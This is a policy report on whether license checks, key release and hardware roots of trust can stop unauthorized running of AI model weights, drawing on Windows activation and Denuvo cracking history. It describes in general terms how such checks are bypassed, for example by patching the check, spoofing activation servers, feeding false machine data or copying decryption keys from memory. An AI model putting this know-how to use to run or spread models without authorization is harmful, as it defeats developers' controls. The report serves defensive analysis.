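# Can run-time license checks keep capable AI models from running without authorization?

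## What a license check does and whom it has to stop

A run-time license check is a test that a program performs, at startup or while running, to determine whether this copy may run on this machine at this time. If the test fails, the program stops. Software companies have relied on such checks for decades. *ECAKP* (2011) describes the common forms. A dongle is a small device that the customer must plug into the computer for the program to run. A key file stores the limits of the license in encrypted form, and the program reads it at every start. Product activation, which requires no shipping or extra hardware, has replaced much of the use of dongles and key files. All of these are forms of digital rights management (DRM), the technology that limits how a buyer can use or copy software or media.

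Researchers have proposed similar checks for AI models and for the chips that run them. A developer might want a capable model to stop working after a customer's one-year license ends, or want a stolen copy to be useless to the thief. Disabling a stolen copy is much harder because of what a model physically is.

### Weights and the software that runs them

Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage and contain nearly everything that was expensive to make. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), RAND estimated at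 the time. To run the model, someone who has the weights needs only suitable hardware and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND adds that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Weights do nothing on their own. Inference software loads them into memory and computes the model's answers, and it is an ordinary program that its user can copy, edit or replace. A list of numbers cannot test whether anyone has paid, so a license check for a model has to sit somewhere else: in the inference software, on a server, or in the chip. (Developers can also train or encrypt the weights so that they are useless without a key.)

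A hospital, for example, might license a model for one year and run it on its own computers. RAND calls this on-premises deployment and counts it among five settings in which a developer has to protect weights. When a technician starts the inference software, it sends a few facts, such as the license number and an identifier for the machine, to an activation server before loading anything. This server, run by the seller or the hospital, grants copies permission to run. It checks whether the license has expired or is already in use on another machine, then sends back an answer with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. The signature keeps the hospital from forging a "yes". The inference software verifies the signature, then loads the weights if the answer is yes, or shows a message and closes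 if it is no.

### A yes or no, and a missing ingredient

The check can fail even if the server's records are accurate and the signature can't be forged, because an instruction in a program on the hospital's own disk determines whether the weights load. Someone who changes that instruction can make the program load the weights whatever the server sent, without breaking the cryptography. *VirtSC* (2019), a paper on protecting programs from tampering, gives the example of an attacker who alters specific bytes of a program so that it skips validating the license key. A changed copy or added tool that lets protected software run without permission is called a crack.

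Security researchers use the term "man at the end" for an attacker who receives the software and has full control of the machine it runs on. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) lists bypassing license checks among this attacker's aims and notes that the defender can rely only on protections inside the software or on remote servers.

License checks protect AI models less well than they protect games or office software. A game's license check is built into the game, so a cracker has to remove it. A model's value lies in its weights, which are stored in a data file. If that file is unencrypted and in a format that other inference software can read, the customer can load it into a program that has no license check, without cracking anything.

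The alternative is to withhold something the program needs until the customer has shown permission. In key release, the seller keeps the weights encrypted on the customer's disk, and the server sends the decryption key only after that permission is shown. An attacker who deletes the test from the software is then left with encrypted weights. The seller can also run part or all of the model on its own server and send back only results. A website chatbot is the extreme case, since its users never hold any weights.

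Neither can simply be skipped, but they are not equally strong. A decryption key and the decrypted weights both have to be in the customer's machine during an authorized run. If the customer can copy either of them then, later runs need no permission. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) included online licensing with a fresh key for every run among the defenses on its test programs, so the technique is available for ordinary software too. With it, the owner's protection depends on whether the customer can read the memory of his own computer, rather than on whether he can edit a program.

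Computation on a server has no such moment of weakness, provided that the customer cannot rebuild the withheld part from its results. But many customers want a local copy because their data are confidential. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives health care and finance as examples. A hospital that has to send every question to the seller loses much of the benefit of a local copy. NTIA also observes that a local copy limits the developer's ability to monitor use and misuse.

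A useful test of any proposed scheme is to assume the attacker has already deleted the check and see whether he still has a working model. If he does, the scheme depended on his honesty or his lack of skill.

### Checks in software and checks in hardware

A software-only check runs on the customer's side as ordinary code on an ordinary computer. Vendors can harden it in many ways. Obfuscation rewrites code so that it works the same but is hard to understand or change. Self-checksumming, the subject of *VirtSC*, lets a program detect changes in its own code. These measures hinder attackers, but their designers do not expect them to hold forever. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* states that they aim to delay attacks and raise their expected cost. *N-Version Obfuscation* (2015) goes further and calls it a safe conjecture, though not a proven result, that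 software cannot be fully tamper-resistant without trusted hardware.

By the standard in *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019), a protection is effective if it saves the vendor more in lost income than it costs to deploy, so merely delaying unauthorized use can be enough. That standard makes sense for a company selling games, but it is a poor one for the owner of a model that a single group could use to do serious harm, because the owner's loss would have little to do with how many sales the delay saved.

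A hardware-rooted check starts from a root of trust, which is a secret and a small piece of code fixed in a chip. All the chip's later checks depend on it, and the user can't change it by replacing the programs on the disk. Such a chip can also provide attestation, a signed statement about what hardware and software is running, which a remote server can use to decide whether to send a key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes what even a simple chip license needs. The chip has to store the license provider's public key in tamper-resistant memory, or the chip's owner could write their own licenses. It also needs a permanent device number, or one license would work on many chips. Each license needs a higher number than the last, or an old license could be used again.

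Putting the license check in hardware is not enough by itself. If the chip only reports "yes" to a program on the disk, an attacker can still change that program. The chip's owner can also tamper with it physically, using whatever tools he can afford. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI chips with a root of trust, secure key storage, attestation and protection against physical tampering, and finds that current commercial chips fall short. The makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification also depend on a separate processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), the part of the processor meant to hide its data even from the machine's owner.

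### The attackers

How strong a check has to be depends on who wants to get past it. RAND's 2024 report sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It paired each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, describing a system able to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the same definitions.

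| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples | Level that should hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
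| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND's wording is more cautious for the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The task force behind the *SL5 Standard* is working to make SL5 an option for AI companies by 2028 or 2029.

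These classes describe attempts to steal from an organization, so they fit license checks only roughly. RAND's outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 start with no access to the target, and getting in is most of their work. A licensed customer starts with an encrypted or license-checked copy of the model on his own machine, in a building he controls. The budgets in the table therefore probably understate what a given attacker can do against a license check.

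The least threatening adversary is a customer whose license has expired but who wants to keep using the product. He may have no more skill than an OC1 attacker, he has signed a contract, and the seller knows whom to sue. Even a weak check deters many such customers, but far from all. According to a 2018 industry survey cited in *VirtSC*, 37% of the software on personal computers was unlicensed.

Insiders at the seller or the customer are dangerous because of their access. An employee who can already reach the decryption keys or the unencrypted weights does not need to break a license check. RAND puts insiders in the same category, OC3, as criminal groups with far more money, because robust defenses against the two cost about the same.

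Cracking communities have modest budgets but a lot of patience, and they publish their cracks. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports a lawsuit in which the maker of a leading game protection accuses a single anonymous person of breaking it on 26 games. That person's resources might place them in OC2, but their effect is well above that level, because people without their skill can download and use the cracks.

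A company can pay for engineers and a hardware laboratory. RAND places industrial espionage in OC3. A large firm could afford OC4's budget, but it lacks a state's legal protection, and courts can seize its assets. States make up OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4-level operations a year, and it warns against judging safety by the cost of developing an attack from scratch. A state that has already built its tools pays only the much lower cost of using them again.

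The holder of leaked weights has no fixed place in this ranking, because he could be anyone on it. If the weights leaked unencrypted, he has no check to break, since none came with them and he chooses his own inference software. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. A check could still stop the holder of such weights only through something else he needs, which in practice means chips. This is slightly easier for large, heavily used models, which NTIA expects to run in commercial data centers more often than small ones. If the weights leaked in encrypted form, their holder is in a worse position than a customer, who can at least study the machine during an authorized run.

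### Four ways to judge a check

License checks in games, consoles and AI chips differ too much to compare only by whether they have been broken, so this report compares them on four measures.

The time to the first break is the time from release to the first working bypass. Public records give only an upper bound because, although hobbyists mostly announce their bypasses, a state or company that breaks a protection has good reason to keep it secret.

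Breaks also differ in the resources and access they require. An attacker may need money, rare skills, special equipment, physical possession of the device, an insider's credentials or a valid license to start from. A break that takes a laptop and one cheap legitimate copy is very different from one that takes a laboratory.

A class break is one break that works on every copy or device of the same kind. To prevent this, *N-Version Obfuscation* proposes giving copies different internal algorithms, so that a tampered copy works on the attacker's machine but fails on others, and the attacker has to start again for each machine. Its solution covers only software that works with a server. Many license checks work this way, but the solution doesn't help against a copy that never goes online.

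The last measure is whether the owner can repair the damage. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) describes a license check that changes with each update. The vendor can issue keys that will also work with future versions, but a cracker who has seen only the current version cannot. This works well against people who want the next version, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a version that has already been cracked, and a model that someone can run today will run just as well in five years. If the flaw is in code permanently built into a chip, it may be impossible to repair without making new chips.

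A class break spreads its development cost over everyone who uses it. To take invented figures, suppose a software break costs $100,000 to develop and a million people use it. Each user's share is ten cents. If a different product can be broken only by a hardware modification costing $500 per device, most users would not bother. The software break costs less per user once more than 200 people share it.

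By that arithmetic, hardware is the better defense against mass piracy, but it can be the weaker one against an attacker acting alone. He pays the whole $100,000 for the software break but perhaps $500 to modify a single device, plus the cost of working out how to modify it, which the example leaves out. If he needs 10,000 chips to run a large model for many users, the modifications cost $5 million. That is half the maximum budget of an OC4 operation, and a state might consider it a minor expense even though it would ruin a piracy scene.

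AI assistance lowers the development cost in that example, and it did so quickly during 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, guided by a researcher who didn't specialize in that branch of cryptography, had found a weakness in the digital signature scheme HAWK in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, had come through two years of expert review, and the attack halved its effective key size. The attack broke no license checks, because nobody had deployed HAWK, and HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to attack. But programs and chips use signatures to recognize genuine licenses, and the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) called it especially concerning that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.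 The more direct evidence concerns reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. Spence and colleagues tested AI agents on 19 unpublished programs, most of them in both plain and protected versions. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra cost about $13.50 per attempt, and protection multiplied its cost per point scored by only 1.5, compared with 3.4 for GPT-5.6-Sol and between 9 and 35 for weaker models. The programs averaged about 17,000 lines, far fewer than the largest commercial products, and safety refusals cut short many runs of the public version of GPT-6-Astra. Refusals are only partly reassuring, because Doria, De Rosa and colleagues found in *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, matched top human analysts on two small programs.

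## Windows and Office activation since 2001

Microsoft has the longest public record with activation servers. It tested product activation in Office for two years, then built it into Office XP and Windows XP in 2001. The software industry had given up strict copy protection long before, because it caused honest customers more trouble than it was worth. Directions on Microsoft's *Operating System Activation Aims at Piracy* (2001) attributes the return of copy protection to the spread of the internet, which let large numbers of customers easily contact the manufacturer. Microsoft aimed only to stop "casual copying", in which someone buys one copy and installs it on several computers. It cited an estimate that this made up as much as half of all piracy.

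### Windows XP and its exceptions

The buyer of a boxed copy of Windows XP had 30 days to activate it. According to Microsoft's technical description, Windows sent the activation server two numbers. One came from the product key, which was different for every copy. The other summarized ten features of the PC, such as its graphics card, hard disk and amount of memory, so the server could detect when a key was used on a second PC. To protect privacy, Windows sent only a few bits about each feature. For the processor's serial number it sent six bits, which allow only 64 values. If the server accepted the request, it returned a certificate with Microsoft's digital signature.

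Windows checked the hardware again at every login to stop people from using a copy of an activated hard disk in another PC. Because honest customers also change their hardware, a desktop PC stayed activated until six of the measured features had changed, or four if the network adapter was new or missing. Customers could also reactivate over the internet on substantially different hardware four times a year.

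Most copies never went through this process. PC manufacturers could activate Windows in the factory, and Microsoft expected more than 80% of new PCs to be activated this way. On many of them, Windows looked for the manufacturer's data in the PC's built-in startup software and did not contact Microsoft if it found a match. Customers without an internet connection could phone Microsoft, read out 50 digits and type in the 42 digits they got in return. Companies with volume agreements received a key that turned activation off.

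Activation failed early, most seriously through the exception for corporate customers. In August 2001, two months before Windows XP went on sale, Redmond Magazine's *Inside Activation* (2001) reported that a German company had found a way to bypass activation. A former Microsoft developer recalls in Tom's Hardware's *Legendary Microsoft developer reveals the true story behind the most famous product* that someone leaked a genuine corporate key five weeks before the release. Copies installed with that key never needed to contact Microsoft. By February 2002, there was also a program that generated keys. BetaNews' *Keygen Beats Windows Product Activation* (2002) described it as a bigger problem than the earlier cracks, because Microsoft could disable cracks and leaked keys with an update but would struggle to tell generated keys from real ones.

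Microsoft responded to the leaks with Service Pack 1, a large free update. According to ITPro Today's *Technical details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP*, the update would not install on copies made with either of two leaked keys. Those copies kept running without it.

### Activation servers for large customers

Before Windows Vista, each corporate customer used one key per product on all its machines, and no server checked the key, according to domain-b's *Microsoft overhauls antipiracy technology for Vista and Longhorn* (2006). A Microsoft manager told eWeek that thieves could easily steal the Windows XP keys because every employee's computer stored them unencrypted.

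In October 2006, Microsoft (2006) announced the Software Protection Platform, a new set of licensing technologies for Windows Vista and the next version of Windows Server. It let Microsoft block individual stolen keys and looked for signs of tampering. It also ended the corporate exemption. Directions on Microsoft (2006) reported that all customers would have to activate, and warned that this could delay some companies' move to Vista.

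The penalties were mild. A copy that failed the test lost some features, such as Vista's new visual design, and a copy that nobody activated within 30 days went into a reduced mode that still let the user browse the web. Both kept receiving critical security updates. Microsoft promised that its technology "cannot and will not turn off your computer". Today an unactivated copy of Windows 11 shows a watermark and restricts personalization, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft takes out the trash* (2025). A company with hundreds of millions of paying users has good reason to be lenient, because even a tiny rate of false alarms would lock out many of them.

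Crackers got around Vista's licensing before the public could buy it, by mixing files from test and final versions. On December 14, 2006, about six weeks before Vista's general release, Microsoft (2006) issued an update against these copies. In the same statement, Microsoft said it expected its measures "to be attacked or worked-around".

Large customers could not reasonably have every office computer contact Microsoft, and some of their machines had no internet connection. Microsoft therefore let them run their own activation servers, called Key Management Service (KMS) hosts. Microsoft's *Activation and Resulting Internet Communication in Windows Vista* recommends them for networks of 25 or more computers. The customer activates the host with Microsoft once, and after that the office computers contact only the host. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* says that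 each activation lasts 180 days and that a computer tries to renew it every seven days.

Windows computers activate only once the host has counted at least 25 machines. Petri's *Unlocking the Power of Microsoft KMS* says that Microsoft set this minimum mainly to discourage individuals from running a host for a few PCs at home. One host can activate an unlimited number of computers, regardless of how many licenses the customer has bought, and Microsoft stated in 2006 that it did not use activation to bill volume customers. So for large customers, activation was meant to show that a copy was on the network of some company that had an agreement with Microsoft, not to count that company's copies.

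### What exceptions add for a forger

Every exception gave Windows one more kind of evidence to accept as permission:

| Route | Since | Intended for | What the computer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online activation | 2001 | Buyers of boxed copies | A certificate signed by Microsoft |
| Telephone activation | 2001 | PCs without a connection | A code that the user types in |
| Factory activation | 2001 | Buyers of new PCs | Data in the PC's startup software |
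| Volume key | 2001, ended with Vista | Large customers | The key alone |
| KMS host | Vista | Large networks | An answer from a server on the customer's premises |
| Multiple-use key | Vista | Company machines rarely on the network | Microsoft's answer, given directly, by phone or through another computer |
| Digital license | 2015 | Windows 10 and later | A record at Microsoft that matches the PC's hardware |

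A forger needs to defeat only the weakest of these activation methods. Even if the signed certificate can't be counterfeited, the forger can get around it when the same copy of Windows also accepts an answer from a server on the customer's premises. Everything that server needs to give a valid answer must be on the premises too. Microsoft shipped the same server software to all its volume customers, so one good imitation could work for everyone.

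A supplier of AI models would come under the same pressure. Suppose that a hospital wants to run a licensed model on a network with no outside connection. The supplier can give the hospital its own activation server, accept codes that a technician carries in by hand, or exempt the hospital from the check. Microsoft tried all three. The supplier also has to decide how long each permission lasts. With Microsoft's 180 days, the model could keep running for almost six months after the supplier had canceled the license. With seven days, the hospital would lose the model whenever its activation server was down for more than a week. (Licenses for chips would involve the same choice.)

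The supplier's one advantage over Microsoft is that it might have only a few hundred customers of this kind, so it could give each of them a different secret inside a tamper-resistant device. A copied server would then work for one customer's copies at most. The device would still have to supply a decryption key, not just a yes or no.

### The bypasses on record

In November 2024 a group of hackers announced that it could permanently activate almost any version of Windows and Office. According to gHacks' *Hackers claim to have cracked Microsoft's software licensing protection almost entirely*, the group also said that its older bypass of volume licensing had worked for at least 17 years, and its older bypass of digital licenses since 2018.

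If the first figure is right, the volume bypass dates from 2007 or earlier. Vista went on general sale in January 2007, so customer-run activation would have been open to forgery for almost as long as it has existed. The figure comes from the group itself, but Microsoft has since acknowledged that attackers exploit fake and cloned KMS hosts. The bypass gave users the same 180-day activation that a real corporate computer gets, and they could renew it indefinitely.

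The digital-license bypass achieved more because its result was permanent. A digital license is Microsoft's record that a particular machine may run Windows, and it lets the owner reinstall Windows without a key. The bypass obtained these licenses for machines whose owners had paid nothing. Because the licenses look genuine, Microsoft had much the same difficulty with them as with the generated keys of 2002.

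The group released its new method in February 2025. Android Authority's *This open-source tool can activate practically every Windows and Office release* (2025) reported that it covered every edition of Windows since Windows 7 and every version of Office since 2013. It also unlocked add-ons that Microsoft sells separately, including security updates for Windows 10 after ordinary support ended in October 2025. Windows Central recounts that the technology journalist Ed Bott tested the tools that February, activated a PC, gave it three years of the paid security updates, and had similar success with Office.

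Earlier methods had each imitated one route to activation. The new one attacked the Software Protection Platform itself, the part of Windows that determines whether a copy is authorized. The hackers praised the platform as advanced, well built and far better than the system in Windows XP. It had lasted 18 years before this attack, but that is weak evidence of its strength, because for most of that time attackers had easier methods and little reason to attack it directly.

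Neither Android Authority nor TechSpot mentions an insider or special equipment. On RAND's scale, this looks like the work of a few skilled people, perhaps OC2 or the lower end of OC3. Anyone can use the resulting class break without skill.

### Microsoft's repairs since then

Android Authority noted in February 2025 that the group was distributing its tools through a website Microsoft owns, and that Microsoft had not removed them. Both outlets also repeated an allegation that Microsoft employees had used the tools when ordinary activation failed.

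The first visible fix came in November 2025. According to Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* (2025), a monthly update disabled a bypass that had extended activation from the usual 180 days to January 2038. Microsoft's release notes did not mention the change, and the digital-license bypass and the new 2025 method both still worked. Most people want the security fixes in Windows updates, which gives Microsoft leverage that a supplier whose AI model had been cracked would lack.

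In December 2025 Microsoft closed its automated telephone line for activation. HotHardware's *Microsoft Ends This Decades-Old Offline Activation Method For Windows* explains that research labs and factories had relied on it for computers they deliberately keep offline. Microsoft still supports offline activation, but someone now has to sign in to a website from another device and pass a test meant to keep out bots. Microsoft uses the sign-in account only to control access to the website and does not link it to the license.

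In July 2026 Microsoft described the existing KMS system as "Software-only; vulnerable to spoofing" and announced that hosts will have to prove their identity with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can produce attestations. The requirement starts with the next long-term release of Windows Server, for which Microsoft had given no date by late July. TechSpot thought this might end piracy through fake hosts on the internet. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11* disagreed on the grounds that the new check applies to the server and changes nothing on the PC, and a fake server has no component that could perform it.

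Notebookcheck has the better argument for now. Proof from an honest server stops forgeries only if PCs reject servers that offer no proof, and Microsoft did not say in its announcement that they will. Older copies of Windows would have to keep accepting answers without proof, or the offices that use them would lose their activation. Even if a PC did require proof, its owner could alter the software that checks for it.

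Microsoft protects its own side of the system far more heavily. Shekhar's *Announcing* (2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, reports that the Windows licensing service handles billions of requests a day and now keeps its most valuable keys in dedicated security hardware and runs its computations inside TEEs. None of the press reports describes a bypass that involved breaking into this service.

### Why most companies still pay

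Windows and Office remained very profitable throughout. Activation may have reduced casual copying, as Microsoft intended, but overall rates of unlicensed use show no clear effect. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that 35% of software installed worldwide in 2005 was unlicensed. Microsoft cited the same percentage for 2006, and the figure in the 2018 survey mentioned earlier was 37%. These estimates come from an interested party, cover all software, and draw on a changing mix of countries, so they cannot show what would have happened without activation, but they make it hard to argue that activation solved the problem of unlicensed copying.

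Companies pay mainly for reasons outside the software. Most PCs come with a copy of Windows that the manufacturer has already paid for. Microsoft can audit customers under its volume agreements, and refuses technical support for pirated copies. Cheating is also difficult to hide inside a company. According to Windows Central, a bypass can save hundreds of dollars per machine, so a company with 2,000 PCs might save several hundred thousand. But its IT staff would all know, and any one of them could report the company after a quarrel. Windows Central considers detection by Microsoft unlikely in many cases but still warns businesses in particular against the risk.

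US law adds to that risk. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. Violators can face civil claims, and those who act willfully and for profit can go to prison.

This deters companies with assets in the United States and named people with careers to lose. It does little against anonymous groups or people in countries that will not enforce it, and nothing against a foreign intelligence service. The owner of an AI model might also have trouble invoking it, because it is doubtful whether the model's weights count as a copyrighted work, although the inference software does.

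So a model supplier could expect most hospitals and banks to respect even a weak license check, as they do with Windows. But they are not the customers who would use a capable model to cause serious harm, and the risk of an audit will not deter someone who plans a crime far worse than software piracy.

Microsoft has meanwhile moved toward a product that relies less on activation. A perpetual Office license covers programs that run entirely on the customer's computer, so once someone has cracked them, Microsoft can withhold only updates and support. The maker of Denuvo, which protects games with occasional online checks, has much the same problem because the whole game is on the player's machine. A Microsoft 365 subscription includes similar programs along with email, file storage and AI features that run on Microsoft's servers, and cracking the programs doesn't give access to those services.

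## Denuvo and the value of delay, 2014 to 2026

Denuvo Anti-Tamper is software that publishers build into PC games so that only paying customers can play them. Its maker, a Salzburg company also called Denuvo, grew out of a Sony subsidiary that had sold an earlier form of copy protection. The security company Irdeto bought the company in January 2018. Denuvo is the strongest check in wide commercial use that relies only on software on the customer's side. In a spring 2026 article about pirates bypassing it, Tom's Hardware wrote that many people had regarded it as the benchmark for PC game protection.

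Denuvo sells publishers time before a game is cracked and does not promise that the game will stay uncracked. When crackers first broke its protection in 2014, the company conceded that "every protected game eventually gets cracked", and in 2018 it described its job as protecting initial sales. By that standard, it can succeed even if every game it protects is eventually cracked.

### How Denuvo ties a game to one machine

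A Denuvo game requires online activation. The software collects facts about the PC's hardware, and the activation server returns what crackers call a ticket, an authorization for that copy on that machine. If the player copies the game to another PC, it needs a new ticket. Each game license covers five machines in any 24 hours. A new processor, or sometimes an update to the game or to Windows, can make the same PC count as a new machine.

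Denuvo differs from Windows mainly in spreading its checks through the game's own code, so there is no single test to remove. It also obscures parts of that code by translating them into instructions for an invented processor, which a small program inside the game imitates. To read those parts, a cracker must first work out how the invented processor behaves. Antipov notes in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* ("Why Denuvo is so hard to crack") that someone who understands one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks.

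Crackers therefore have to work on each game separately. The checks sit in different places in different code, and what a cracker learns from one game only partly carries over to the next. On the measures introduced earlier, Denuvo's best feature for most of its history was that a crack for one game was not a class break.

License checks can also cause problems for legitimate customers. In November 2021 several games stopped working, reportedly because Denuvo had let one of its internet addresses expire. Players have long complained that the checks slow games down, which Denuvo denies. Digital Foundry, which tests game performance, found that a pirated copy of *Resident Evil Village* ran much better than the official version, although the pirates had also removed a second protection made by the publisher, Capcom. Capcom later released an update that eliminated the difference.

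The supplier of an AI model could not simply buy the same protection. Denuvo mixes its checks into the game's code, which is what the pirate wants, and model weights contain no code to mix them into. The supplier could encrypt the weights and use obfuscated software to hide how it decrypts them. But a game cracker has to deal with every check that a player might run into, while a weight thief needs to copy the decrypted numbers only once. (Theory also limits what obfuscation can hide.)

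### Who cracks games, and how they work

Cracking groups are small teams of mostly anonymous volunteers who compete to release a working copy first. Of the 3,164 groups that released pirated software, films and other media between 2003 and 2009, most were active for no more than two months.

A cracker starts by buying the game, because he needs a genuine copy to study. He publishes the crack on a forum or a private file-sharing site, usually with a text file that names the group and sometimes lists cryptocurrency addresses. Repackers then compress the cracked game into a smaller download and distribute it to many more people. The Reddit community CrackWatch lists the protected games that are still uncracked, so publishers and pirates usually learn of a crack within hours.

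Many crackers are motivated by principle as well as competition. Empress, one of the few people able to crack Denuvo alone, wanted games to remain playable after their publishers stopped supporting them. A 21-year-old known as Voksi promised to keep cracking Denuvo until no game used it, according to Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018).

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* observes that breaking Denuvo takes a combination of skill, stubbornness and free time that is hard to find among people who work for nothing. The time to each crack in the dates that follow therefore depends on how many capable people were interested that year, as well as on the strength of the protection. A state that wanted to break a protected model could pay a hundred such people to work on it full time.

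### From the first uncracked months to same-day cracks

The first game protected by Denuvo, *FIFA 15*, came out in September 2014. On December 1 the Chinese group 3DM announced that it had broken the protection after about a month of work. That was unusually long at the time, since someone with moderate skill could remove an older check in an afternoon.

Denuvo's next version was much harder to crack. In January 2016 the founder of the cracking group 3DM, who used the name Bird Sister, said the group had almost given up on cracking *Just Cause 3*. She predicted that if the trend continued, there would be no free games to play in two years. Kotaku Australia reported shortly afterwards that cracking times had gone from hours or days to weeks and months. 3DM also said it would stop cracking single-player games for a year to see whether sales rose, though Kotaku Australia noted that people disputed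 those reports.

Her prediction failed before the two years were up. By October 2017, crackers had cracked four major games on their release days, including *FIFA 18* and *Middle-earth: Shadow of War*, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) titled a blog post *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*. According to Tom's Hardware, the improved version had given publishers about a year and a half of near-immunity.

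Publishers responded by adding layers of protection. Ubisoft released *Assassin's Creed Origins* in late 2017 with Denuvo inside a second obfuscation tool, along with Ubisoft's own license check. The Italian group CPY took three months to crack it. Denuvo then built more obfuscation into its own product, and during 2018 cracking a game again took weeks or months. In 2019, crackers sped up again and broke several big releases within a week.

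Two failures in this period came mostly from how the games were distributed rather than from the strength of the protection. In late 2018 crackers released *Hitman 2* three days before its official release, because some customers who had preordered it already had copies. In 2019 the publisher Bethesda sold *Rage 2* through two online stores, but only one store's version had Denuvo, so pirates copied the other. Bethesda removed Denuvo from the protected version two days later, since it now burdened only paying customers. Leaving one version unprotected would be worse with an AI model, because a single unprotected copy of the weights, on a test server or with a business partner, would make the checks on all the other copies pointless.

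### Two crackers for most of the market

Denuvo's best years were 2020 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two people were cracking it, first Empress and then voices38, the anonymous cracker whom Denuvo later sued. They worked steadily but slowly. Most protected games stayed uncracked, and the rest were cracked long after release.

The software was still far from unbreakable. Two individuals kept breaking it, apparently without a laboratory or a large budget, starting from copies that anyone could buy. That is roughly OC2, the second-lowest class on RAND's scale. Publishers were safe because these two people had dozens of protected games to work through. The owner of a single leading model protected by this kind of check would not have that advantage, because everyone able to break the check would be working on the same target.

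The shortage of skilled people may not last either. The AI agents in the tests described earlier worked on protected programs much smaller than a modern game, but a check that relies on a scarcity of patient experts may be vulnerable to any tool that can do long, tedious work at low cost.

### The bypasses of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new method on the game *Persona 5 Royal*. Pirates call it a bypass, and reserve the word "crack" for changing the game's code to remove or disable the checks. A bypass leaves the checks in place but feeds them false information about the machine they are running on, so that they pass as they would for a paying customer.

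MKDev's method deceived the check, so pirates no longer had to take each game apart. That requirement had been Denuvo's best protection, and without it pirates had something close to a class break. Other groups quickly adapted the method. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* running an hour after its release in early 2026 and *Crimson Desert* on its first day. TechSpot reported that one group, DenuvOwO, was releasing tens of bypassed games a day.

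In April 2026 HotHardware summarized reports that pirates could crack or bypass every single-player game that Denuvo had protected, apart from those for virtual reality. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* shows that the claim rests on CrackWatch's own list. The people who keep that list are not neutral, but members of their community download the games and try them, so false entries would not survive long. Neither outlet reports a denial from Irdeto.

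People who use the bypass have to turn off several Windows security features and install software that has complete control of the PC. Tom's Hardware warned that if the method became popular, hundreds of thousands of computers could be left vulnerable. Even the makers of the bypasses urge users to turn the features back on after playing. Some well-known repackers refused to distribute these releases at first, but changed their minds when a later version required fewer changes.

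That danger probably keeps some people from pirating games on the PC they use for banking. It would do little to stop a person or small group from running an unauthorized AI model, because they could use a separate computer with nothing else on it and disconnect it from the internet.

### Irdeto's countermeasures and the hunt for voices38

Irdeto said in March 2026 that it was working on stronger versions of Denuvo, and promised that they would not need deeper access to the player's PC or slow games down. These limits make its task harder. Denuvo runs with the same privileges as any ordinary program, and Kirigiri, who releases bypassed games, argued that it can therefore never reliably detect deception beneath Windows. Kirigiri has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument applies to any program that relies on a machine the attacker controls for information about its environment.

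TechSpot noted that the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* seemed harder to bypass and held out for a few days instead of hours. HotHardware repeated a claim by the social media account Pirat_Nation that Denuvo and the publisher 2K might require some games to go online every 14 days. If they did, paying players without a connection would lose access to their games after two weeks, while a cracked copy with the checks removed would never need to go online.

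Full cracks also got faster. On May 22, 2026, voices38 cracked *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its launch day, and in September released cracks for five games in one day. In July, pirates brought the bypass to Linux, where testers reported that it worked with 173 games.

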